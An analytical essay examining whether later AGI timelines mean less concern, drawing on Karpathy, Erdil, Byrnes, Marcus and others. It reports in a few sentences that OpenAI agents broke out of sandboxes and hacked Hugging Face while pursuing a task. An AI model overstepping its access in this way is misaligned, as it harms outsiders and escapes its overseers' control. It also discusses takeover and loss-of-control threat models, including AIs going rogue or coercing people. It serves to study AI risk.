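In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that current AI agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about ten years. He had led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and was running an education start-up, Eureka Labs, when he spoke to Patel. He uses the definition of AGI he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. That includes physical work, which he said most people now leave out.

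He suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern. He said nobody would hire the agents of 2025 because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought all of these problems were fixable. He based his ten-year estimate on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

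Karpathy gave a more detailed argument from his time at Tesla, which he calls the "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each nine takes the same amount of work, even though it removes fewer failures than the one before. He thinks his team got through two or three nines in five years. At that rate, it would get through four to six in a decade.

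The argument matters for agents because small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes do better than this, so the calculation is pessimistic.

Patel objected that LLMs already have the common sense that self-driving teams spent years trying to build, so bringing AI to a new field might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much faster than anything physical, but he thought LLMs still had too many gaps for the comparison to hold. Mowshowitz made a stronger objection in his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy expected progress to continue at about its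 past rate, but Mowshowitz found it bizarre to think that 2025 to 2035 would resemble 2015 to 2025, given that investment was now much larger and AI was already speeding up AI research. Events in 2026 have mostly supported Mowshowitz's view.

According to Fortune (2025), Karpathy called his own timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. One technology executive wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. That audience took a long timeline as bad news about AI companies. But Karpathy also talked about what would happen after the decade.

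### How people could lose control without a takeover

Patel asked Karpathy what a civilisation with superintelligent AI would feel like. Karpathy expected it to be "extremely foreign" and said he was nervous about a gradual loss of control and understanding, which he called the most likely outcome.

It would begin with people handing over tasks. Karpathy expects this to happen gradually. He gave the example of a call centre where AI systems take 80% of the calls and people take the rest, with each person also supervising a team of five AIs. Over time, AIs would take on more of the work, both in call centres and across the economy. Each step could make sense for the company that takes it.

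Fewer people would then understand how things work. A supervisor who never takes the routine calls learns less about them than someone who takes them all day, and the next supervisor may never have taken one. Karpathy expects people to "layer all this stuff everywhere" until hardly anyone knows what the layers underneath do.

Patel pointed out that people can lose understanding without losing control. Company directors may know little about what their company does, and a president has enormous power without understanding most of what the government does. Karpathy accepted the point but said he expected people to lose both. He imagined many competing AI systems that gradually become more autonomous, with some going rogue and the others fighting them off. If that happened, people would depend on the loyal systems for protection, which would make those systems even harder to do without.

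Patel suggested that on this account people lose control because the AIs compete, not because they are smarter than us. Karpathy replied that many of the AIs would still be tools acting for particular people, who might well control them. But society as a whole could lose control, in the sense that it would no longer get the outcomes people want.

A toy example shows how this can happen when every system obeys its owner. Suppose ten companies each run an AI system and pay people to check its work. A company that stops checking saves 5 units of money, but the resulting errors cost all ten companies, including itself, 1 unit each. Stopping is therefore worth 4 units to a company whatever the others do. When all ten have stopped, each has saved 5 units and lost 10, so each is 5 units worse off than if all had kept checking. A company that starts checking again on its own loses another 4.

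This danger doesn't require any AI to want power, so LeCun's argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate doesn't address it. An off switch doesn't help much either, because in the example all the switches work but no company wants to be the first to use one.

Karpathy's remarks about education suggest he thinks people eventually couldn't reverse the loss of control. Reversibility is the important question because markets have always produced outcomes that nobody chose, and people don't usually call this an existential catastrophe. He said his "personal big fear" was that humanity would be disempowered while AI built the future, and he mentioned *WALL-E*, a film in which machines look after people who have become idle and helpless. He had started Eureka Labs to help people keep up, but when Patel asked if education could keep humanity in control, he said it was "a losing game" in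 the long term. He thought people who understood enough could stay involved in decisions during a transitional period, but probably not afterward.

Karpathy gave no probability of extinction and said he didn't know what such a world would look like. He described his picture of competing AIs as what he would write if he wrote science fiction. He was also fairly hopeful about life in that world, where he thinks people might study for the same reasons they now go to the gym. He worries about a less violent outcome than many others in this debate do, but a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone were comfortable.

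His expectation of slow progress makes this fear more plausible. He told Patel that AI would blend into the long-standing 2% annual growth of rich economies, as computers and mobile phones did. At 2%, an economy is 22% larger after ten years. At 20%, a rate Patel considers possible, it is about six times as large. People would probably notice if they were losing control of an economy growing at 20%, but at 2% there might never be a moment when anyone raised the alarm.

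### Did Karpathy's date move in 2026?

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks of the interview. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, described this as a complete reversal and part of a wider move towards shorter timelines.

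That is a slight exaggeration. In October Karpathy had already called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily, but complained that they couldn't replace an employee. After the change, he still advised people with important code to watch the models "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes him saying that the next few years of LLM development would be "especially formative". In July he denied a rumour that he had already left, as 杨 (2026) reports in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*. He gave no new date for AGI on any of these occasions, so his latest public estimate is still the one from October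 2025. One of his reasons for that estimate was that agents don't work, which he says is no longer true for programming. He hasn't stated a timeline shorter than a decade, though that would be a natural conclusion.

He has, however, experienced the first steps of the process he described. The Decoder reports that his ability to write code by hand is slowly atrophying. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. If the engineers spent the same total time reading code as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Automated tests and AI reviewers could make up for that by catching more bugs than people did, but they wouldn't restore the engineers' understanding of the code. The post also warns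 that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

Karpathy's new job is to help automate this kind of work. His choice of employer is weak evidence about how worried he is, because Anthropic does the same work while publishing the warning.

### What Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, five years after the end of Karpathy's decade. But in his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, he predicted that within a year AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

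Patel was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. Their main dispute was over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both said that this difference wasn't huge, and that either probability was high enough that the world needed a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary to make superintelligence go well.

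The arithmetic supports the insiders who expect slow progress and are still worried. If Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on how dangerous an early explosion would be if it happened, Kokotajlo's estimate of the overall risk from one would be somewhat more than 2.5 times Erdil's. That difference is much smaller than the gap between Ng's estimate of one in 10 million and Christiano's of 50%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether to pause AI development, which Erdil thinks would be premature. Patel put the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" at the top of the episode. Someone could make this argument for choosing the moment carefully and still think the danger is serious.

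Their deeper disagreement is about how future AIs will treat people, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. The hopeful view is that AIs will stay nice. Developers make today's models from human writing and human feedback, so more powerful versions may be something like descendants who inherit our values. The pessimistic view is that a weak system that depends on people has every reason to behave well, so its behaviour is little evidence of how a system that doesn't need them would act. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models without the models turning on them, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face show that a usually helpful model can harm outsiders while pursuing a task.

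Patel introduced Erdil as someone who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone within a few years, and Erdil seems to be the more hopeful of the two about how AIs will behave. He is therefore the weakest example here of an insider with a long timeline and high concern. But he shows that someone with a 2040 median can still think the world is badly unprepared and could run out of time before 2029.

The debate also covered the idea that misalignment might slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because a company that can't trust its AIs' research has to spend time checking it. If so, a timeline could be long partly because of the danger, which is nearly the opposite of the usual inference that a long timeline means less danger.

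### Why Byrnes worries about what comes after LLMs

Byrnes thinks LLMs will probably plateau before they reach AGI. He works on what he calls brain-like AGI, because he thinks AGI will probably use something similar to the algorithm in the human brain that lets people work things out, get things done and invent technology. Researchers only partly understand this algorithm, but Byrnes places it in the family of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to choose actions that will earn it reward.

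In 2024 Byrnes said his timeline was roughly similar to that of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, whose median he gave as 2050. He thought LeCun's was roughly similar too. Both men also thought that LLMs wouldn't lead to AGI, and they expected AGI to work in related ways, since LeCun is also trying to build systems that plan with a model of the world. But LeCun has no concerns about extinction, while Byrnes thinks work on AI safety is overwhelmingly valuable.

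Byrnes explained his reasoning with a story in which aliens stand for AGI and dots in the sky stand for LLMs. Extremely competent and ambitious aliens are almost certain to come to Earth in ever-growing numbers, but nobody knows when, or whether they will care about people. When a scientist sees the dots and announces that the aliens will arrive within ten years, everyone suddenly becomes interested in preparing. The dots turn out to be small meteors. That is good news, but the aliens are still coming, and people know as little about them as before.

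So doubts about LLMs can leave a person's concern unchanged. They can also increase it, because much of the preparation for AGI assumes that it will be an LLM. Byrnes complains that many safety researchers confidently guess from today's LLMs which tasks the first AGIs will be good at, how much computing power they will need and which companies will build them. If AGI comes by another route, all of these guesses could be wrong. Regulators who watch only the largest training runs at the largest LLM companies, for example, might not notice that AGI is being developed elsewhere.

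People might also lose a reason for optimism. Karpathy told Patel that LLMs are more like "ghosts" than animals, because they are made by imitating human writing, whereas animals come from evolution. This imitation probably helps explain why LLMs so often know what people would object to. A system that learned mainly by trying to earn reward might lack this understanding, or might have it and not care. Byrnes expects AGI to be a different kind of system from current AIs, so he has less reason than Erdil to take comfort from their niceness.

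A different route could also be safer. LeCun thinks that his systems will have guardrails built in, and someone who doesn't know how AGI will work can't be sure that it will be worse than an LLM. Byrnes is still highly concerned because he thinks AGI's competence will create problems however it works. He thinks that human extinction becomes possible, that permanently overseeing systems that vastly outnumber and outperform people becomes extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, and that developers find it hard to tell in advance whether a system is safe. He also expects people to stop making important scientific discoveries or founding important companies, much as seven-year-olds don't now. Byrnes finds all this obvious, but acknowledges that many clever, prominent people confidently disagree.

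Byrnes's doubts about LLMs look weaker than they did in 2024. Wiblin notes that by mid-2026 models were completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day. LLM-based systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures. If LLMs lead to AGI, Byrnes is wrong about how it will be built and probably about when. He would have better evidence about what AGI will be like, but the consequences he expects from its competence would arrive sooner.

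### Why a later date doesn't reassure them

Suppose someone discovers that AGI will take ten years longer than they thought, but leaves their conditional risk unchanged. Their chance of catastrophe by year *T* becomes what their chance by ten years earlier used to be:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{catastrophe by } T) = P_{\text{old}}(\text{catastrophe by } T - 10)$$

If AGI arrives ten years later, the risk also comes ten years later, but the total stays the same unless something about the delay makes AGI safer. Karpathy, Erdil and Byrnes all attribute the danger to what the systems will be like and how much people will depend on them, which the arrival date doesn't determine.

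| Person and date of statement | Timeline | Source of the danger | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI in about a decade | Competing autonomous systems that fewer and fewer people understand | People remain able to take tasks back |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | AIs that outnumber and outthink people, with no plan for dealing with them | A workable plan, or good evidence that AIs stay nice as they gain power |
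| Byrnes, 2024 | Roughly 2050 | Very competent systems that people can't oversee permanently | A way to align or oversee such systems, whatever algorithm they run |

Extra time could help people achieve the things in the last column, but only if they use it for that.

### Is the danger too vague to rank?

The best objection to all this is that, although the danger could be real, nobody can assess something so distant and vague well enough to put it ahead of problems that are hurting people now. One of Byrnes's critics, who shares his doubts about LLMs, made this argument in 2024. The critic compared AI risk to an alien invasion, saying that there is no sign the aliens are coming and that it would be upsetting to find only meteors and still see money go to anti-alien lasers instead of mosquito nets. The critic argued that without urgency and certainty, AI can't be the world's most pressing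 problem unless people accept some contested philosophical assumptions.

The critic declined to estimate the probability of AGI within 50 years because the uncertainty was too deep for a number to mean much. The critic thought most existing estimates either defer to other people's guesses or extend a straight line on a graph.

The record of past warnings gives this objection some support. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), the AI researcher Lambert (2026) recalls the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024 and writes that the main risks people warned about then did not arrive on schedule. Lambert thinks exaggerating how soon or how severe the risks are is itself harmful, and says those debates also cast doubt on whether open-source AI was viable. Karpathy similarly complained about reputable people who keep getting their predictions wrong. That complaint applies to his own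 prediction too, since a field that has been bad at forecasting dates may be no better at forecasting how people will lose control.

However, not knowing the size of a risk isn't a reason to treat it as small. Anyone who ranks mosquito nets above AI safety is also judging its size, even without writing down a number. If it costs $5,000 to save a life with nets, $100 million saves 20,000 people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. Spending the $100 million on AI safety would therefore save as many lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 400,000, for example from 10% to 9.99975%.

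The critic can reply that nobody knows whether a particular safety project would achieve even that, do nothing, or make things worse. This is a good reply, but it changes the subject from how large the danger is to whether anyone can usefully reduce it. Byrnes answers that some projects would help however AGI arrives, such as building institutions through which companies and governments can cooperate, and patiently explaining to people what AGI would mean. Another participant in the exchange thought that AI risk was hard to beat as a priority even on fairly long timelines, but conceded that technical safety research might then look weak compared with other ways of making AI go well.

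The objection is also stronger against some people's concerns than others. Erdil sees a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, so his concern isn't distant. Karpathy's isn't entirely vague, because people can measure how much work AI does, how many employees could still do it themselves, and whether a company could take it back. Lambert would still say that moving from anxiety about agents, and incidents like the Hugging Face hack, to a fear of extinction "feels very religious". Karpathy's account partly avoids that criticism, because he thinks the most likely future is one where people survive but no longer decide what happens. The objection is strongest against Byrnes, because he is worried about an algorithm that nobody has written yet, and it is much harder to show that preparing now will help.

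## Common confusions between a late date and a low danger

Karpathy and Byrnes have explained at length why they are worried, but someone who knew only when they expect AGI would probably group them with LeCun. Listeners make several mistakes when they infer a person's level of concern from a date. Some of the clearest examples come from September 2026, when staff at AI companies began telling the public that their work might kill everyone.

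### Hearing "not by 2030" as "never"

Early that month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years in the industry, most of them at OpenAI. He told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of LLMs. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he told Cooper not to worry about that scenario. The full headline ends with "by 2030", which a hurried reader could easily miss, especially as the subheading dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" without giving a date.

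Marcus writes that superintelligence doesn't exist yet but presumably will eventually. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon".

Even very worried people can accept the headline that AI probably won't kill everyone by 2030. Suppose Hubinger put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly 10%, spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026. A little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030, leaving about a 96% chance of reaching 2031 without extinction. Hubinger may well put the figure higher or weight it towards the early years, but he could still accept the headline and think the situation is an emergency.

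Marcus disagrees with Hubinger about more than timing. He treats extinction as a series of steps. Superintelligence has to exist, it has to want to take over, people have to fail to unplug it, and the takeover has to kill everyone. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain the last step with any sophistication, and that these people seem to know nothing about how war works. This objection would be just as strong if superintelligence arrived next year.

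Marcus's essay suggests that he doubts AI will cause human extinction, partly for reasons unrelated to timing. But it doesn't show that he expects people to stay in control, because they could lose control permanently without a war of annihilation. He praises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a call to take AI risk seriously, though he finds its account of how AI would kill everyone weak.

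A day before the essay, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Two dire warnings* that he disagreed with Coxon about timing but found his account "disconcerting (and plausible)". Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, took this to mean that Coxon was too alarmist about the time horizon but that nobody should laugh him off. That reading is much closer than "never" but slightly too strong, because Marcus applied "plausible" to Coxon's description of how people at the two companies think, not to the extinction forecast.

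### Hearing doubt about extinction as doubt about all harm

Two weeks later, the technology news site VentureBeat published Carl Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). The headline seems reassuring, but Franzen writes that he is more worried about some people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

Experts make the same mistake about risks in general. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes that the argument for AI doom sounds like dystopian science fiction, and that many reasonable researchers he talks to therefore also dismiss risks that sound nothing like it. Carlini works on some of those risks himself.

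Marcus thinks AI is already causing many harms. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, from October, Marcus (2026) named fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, governments quietly influencing what LLMs tell people, and the taking of artists' and writers' work. He added a wave of computer break-ins that some people had called "Black October" and the chance that AI will bring down the whole economy. He acknowledged that the effects on jobs had been smaller than some people expected. Earlier that month he told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that companies could not regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

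He also thinks talk of extinction makes these problems worse. He says every warning that AI will kill everyone persuades investors to put in billions more, which makes a few companies richer and concentrates power in a way he considers highly dangerous in itself. He offers little evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to put money in. But his worry about powerful companies explains why someone deeply concerned about AI might spend his time attacking other people's concerns about it.

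People also misread *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025 by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its title sounds like a dismissal, but Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They use "normal" to reject the idea of AI as a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that they did not mean "nothing to see here, move along".

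They argue that a new AI ability affects society only after a long series of steps. Somebody has to turn the ability into a product, organisations have to adopt it, and people have to change how they work and what the rules allow. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. In their view, benefits and risks therefore arrive when people deploy AI, and the speed of progress in the lab matters less than most of the debate assumes.

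They use medicine as an example, and some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI can speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for discovery and eight for trials, so the share of the process that AI speeds up, *p*, is 0.2. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the drug takes 8.2 years and the whole process is only 1.22 times as fast. Even if AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take eight years. Getting much below that means changing how trials work, and Kapoor and Narayanan want people to ask whether trials could be faster and more efficient.

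They expect harm from this process as well as delay. Some harms surprised nearly everyone, such as people becoming delusional while talking to chatbots that flattered them. Others that many people predicted, such as AI manipulating elections, had not happened when they wrote. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what 2026 would look like was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it fits their view that institutions need resilience, meaning the ability to cope with harms nobody foresaw.

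Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group, STABL, on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the latest restatement of their views. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available, so they want many defences against AI risks, with resilience at the centre and alignment as only one of them. They still think the pace of social change will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. Their caution about dates is therefore about AI's effects on society, and they would probably give quite different dates for when AI could do a job and when it would be doing that job everywhere.

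Their calm about superintelligence is conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". He and his colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026, and the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

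The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the claim that risks arise at deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from sandboxes, before any customer had bought or adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that an agent able to reach the internet is deployed in every way that matters, and that better security at the target would have helped. But the slow steps of adoption they rely on, such as retraining staff, gave nobody time to intervene.

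### Hearing doubt about LLMs as doubt about AGI

In *AI's "No Fate" Future* (2026), the technology writer and investor M.G. Siegler confuses a late date with a low danger when he explains why LeCun thinks fears of extinction are "bullshit". He says LeCun finds LLMs too rudimentary to lead to AGI, and concludes that LeCun naturally wouldn't expect programs that imitate the way people talk to destroy humanity.

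The claim that LLMs won't lead to AGI may be right, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because somebody may build AGI another way. LeCun runs a company that is trying to. He dismisses the risk of extinction for a separate reason, which is that he thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Byrnes shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs but is very worried about AI risk.

François Chollet, who created a well-known test of AI's ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, has also doubted LLMs for years. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". TechRadar reprinted the remark in October 2026 as its quote of the day, and Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presented it as a criticism of the industry's fixation on LLMs. The remark only makes sense if AGI is reachable and would otherwise have come sooner,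 though someone could mistake it for pessimism about AGI. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue AGI by combining neural networks with automatic program-writing.

A forecast for AGI has to include every route to it. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance of AGI by year *T* is:

$$P(\text{AGI by } T) = 1 - (1 - P_{\text{LLM}})(1 - P_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose a researcher gives LLMs a 10% chance of leading to AGI by 2036 and all other methods a 45% chance. The total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.55, or just over 50%, so this researcher's median is about 2036 even though they think LLMs probably won't lead to AGI by then. A colleague who agrees about LLMs but gives other methods 5% gets a total of about 15%. Both would give the same answer to an interviewer who asked only about LLMs.

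Doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI is still some evidence of a longer timeline. Forecasters can extend the trend in LLM progress, but a method that nobody has made work has no trend to extend, so most will expect it later and be less sure of the date. Data centres built for LLMs could also run other kinds of AI, so a new method might advance quickly once it started to work.

### Hearing a short timeline as alarm

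People also make the reverse mistake of treating an early date as a sign of high danger. The Irish Examiner's headline about Kokotajlo misled readers little, since he does think the danger is great, but the same headline would be plainly wrong about some other people who expect AGI soon.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that he thought AGI had already been achieved, which is the shortest timeline possible. Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Two months earlier, Huang had complained that respected people were doing a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world.

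Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight. He said Meta would need to be rigorous about new safety concerns and careful about what it made freely available. But most of the letter was about what people could do with a superintelligence of their own. His main worry was that others in the industry would use the technology to automate all valuable work and leave everyone else living on handouts.

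These views are common in the industry. Carlini says that many of the people who build the models, and especially the venture capitalists who fund them, believe advanced AI will solve our medical problems, "and so the faster we get there the better". Narayanan said in July that many people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace them within a few years are trying to get rich first. Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to transform society on its own, and that some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same. The two groups agree about the speed of the change but disagree about whether to welcome it.

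A rough calculation shows why both positions are coherent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than:

$$\frac{30 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} = 0.375\%$$

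Someone who puts the conditional risk at 0.1% would reject the delay even if it removed all of the risk, while someone who puts it at 10% would accept the delay if it removed a twenty-sixth of the risk. The calculation doesn't include the date of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 30 million, since new drugs would still need trials, and a smaller benefit in the first year strengthens the case for delay. Counting future generations would strengthen it further.

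People often explain these attitudes by financial interest, which can account equally well for concern and lack of concern. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. Marcus thinks alarm attracts investors. Siegler notes that a slowdown might suit the companies that are already ahead, though he doesn't think that is the main reason their leaders have called for one. These suspicions may be justified, but they don't replace asking someone how likely they think catastrophe is once AGI exists.

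Siegler also thinks some of the alarm predates the forecasts. He writes that many people at AI companies had long believed the end was coming and chose the work partly to prevent it. If he is right, their short timelines made an existing worry more urgent, and someone without that worry could adopt the same timeline and stay calm.

### Taking the date of AGI as the date of danger

Under most definitions, AI could become dangerous in many ways before it counts as AGI. A median AGI forecast of 2040 therefore doesn't imply 14 safe years, though many people assume that the danger starts only when AGI arrives.

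In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for their AGI timelines. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each better and more cheaply than people. Those jobs include a lot of physical work. One respondent thought that more than 10% of jobs need a human-like body, such as those of construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers, and said the dates would be earlier if the question covered only jobs people can do on a laptop. Another would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone, because they expected robots to be the limiting factor.

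Neither respondent said that AI would be harmless until robots could cut hair. Suppose AGI requires abilities 1 to *n*, which arrive in years *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and that some set *D* of those abilities is dangerous on its own. Then:

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{first danger}} = \min_{i \in D} T_i$$

AI becomes dangerous when it gains its first dangerous ability, which may be before it has all the abilities that AGI requires. A forecaster who comes to expect slower progress in robotics will therefore move their AGI date later without changing when they expect the danger to start.

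| Forecast | What has to exist | What could delay the date without delaying the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task as well as a person | Robots |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI that can automate over 90% of jobs | Robots, and the requirement to be cheaper than workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | The slowest occupation, and a limit of five times the cost of human labour |
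| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Robots and the last few tasks |

The conditions about cost are easy to overlook. An employer won't replace a lawyer with an AI that costs ten times as much, but a government might pay far more than that for a better hacker.

Hacking is the clearest case of a dangerous ability that comes early. An AI can hack without a body, and an attacker doesn't have to persuade a hospital to retrain its staff or a regulator to approve anything. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore slow helpful uses of AI much more than harmful ones. On 22 October, after four days of break-ins, Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, warned that things would get much worse before they got better. He urged security leaders to ask their boards for help with "the basics" and said they needed to hold on for about 18 months. Marc Benioff, the chief executive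 of Salesforce, called it a "code red". Fixing the basics is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

According to Franzen, Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone could believe that and also think that AI that can do plumbing is decades away. Erdil similarly sees a real chance that AI will outdo every human expert years before full automation.

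Some dangers probably won't arise until there are robots. An AI that wiped out humanity today would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips, so a system that planned ahead would have a strong reason to keep them alive. This is a fairly good argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against early loss of control, since an AI could pay, trick or threaten people into doing physical work for it. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who has recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, explains why even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of controlling it.

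The worst danger could also come well after AGI. In Karpathy's account, people gradually hand their decisions over to AI, and they might not lose the ability to take them back until years after AI first matches them at every job. So a forecaster who gives a single date for AGI hasn't said when they expect AI to become dangerous. The way to find out is to ask separately about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

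## Do people with longer timelines report less concern?

Karpathy and Byrnes show that someone can expect AGI late and still be seriously worried about AI risk, but two people can't show how common this is. The ideal survey would ask each of many insiders, both worried and unworried, when they expect AGI and how likely they think catastrophe is once it exists. None of the surveys below does all of this, so interpreting each one requires knowing who responded and which questions they answered.

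### A weak link among safety leaders

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the attendees who gave their AGI dates in February 2026 also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median date for AGI was 2033. Their median risk estimate was 25% and the average was 34%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%.

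Attendees who gave later dates tended to report less risk, but the link was weak. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, where 0 means no straight-line trend and −1 means that risk falls in a perfectly straight line as dates get later. A straight-line relationship between the two accounts for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in either one.

If you guessed the average risk estimate of 34% for every attendee, your typical error would be about 24 percentage points. Adjusting each guess for the attendee's predicted AGI date would reduce that error to about 23 points.

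The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a typical spread of about four years. Each extra year on a person's date then goes with a fall in their risk estimate of roughly:

$$0.25 \times \frac{24 \text{ points}}{4 \text{ years}} = 1.5 \text{ points per year}$$

On that slope, an attendee who expected AGI in 2033 would put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 36% on average, and one who expected AGI in 2038 would put it at about 28%, which is still more than one in four.

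Even this small link may be due to chance, because 59 people is a small sample. The usual way to find the range of true correlations that fit the data is to transform the correlation, add a margin that depends on the sample size, and transform back:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(-0.25) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{59-3}} = -0.26 \pm 0.26$$

The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to about zero, so timelines could account for anywhere from none to nearly a quarter of the variation in risk estimates. A survey would need about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of the estimated size.

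The attendees are also an unusual group, since people who see little danger in AI don't usually become AI safety leaders. No attendee put the risk below 5% or gave a date after 2045, so the sample contains nobody like LeCun.

This kind of selection can hide a link as well as exaggerate one, because someone who expects AGI later needs a stronger reason to enter the field. Suppose people go into AI safety only if they see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe from AGI within 20 years. Someone who thinks AGI is 80% likely in that time will join if they put the conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, at 6.25% or more, since 80% of 6.25% is 5%. Someone who thinks AGI is only 20% likely will join only if they put it at 25% or more. Among people who join this way, those with the longest timelines would tend to give the highest conditional risk, even if there were no such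 pattern among AI researchers in general. Nobody follows a rule this exact, but many people probably choose their careers by something like it.

Selection could also create a link between short timelines and high risk estimates. Many attendees belong to the same professional and social circles, and colleagues pick up beliefs from one another. If a circle passes on both beliefs together, they will correlate among its members even if neither is a reason for the other.

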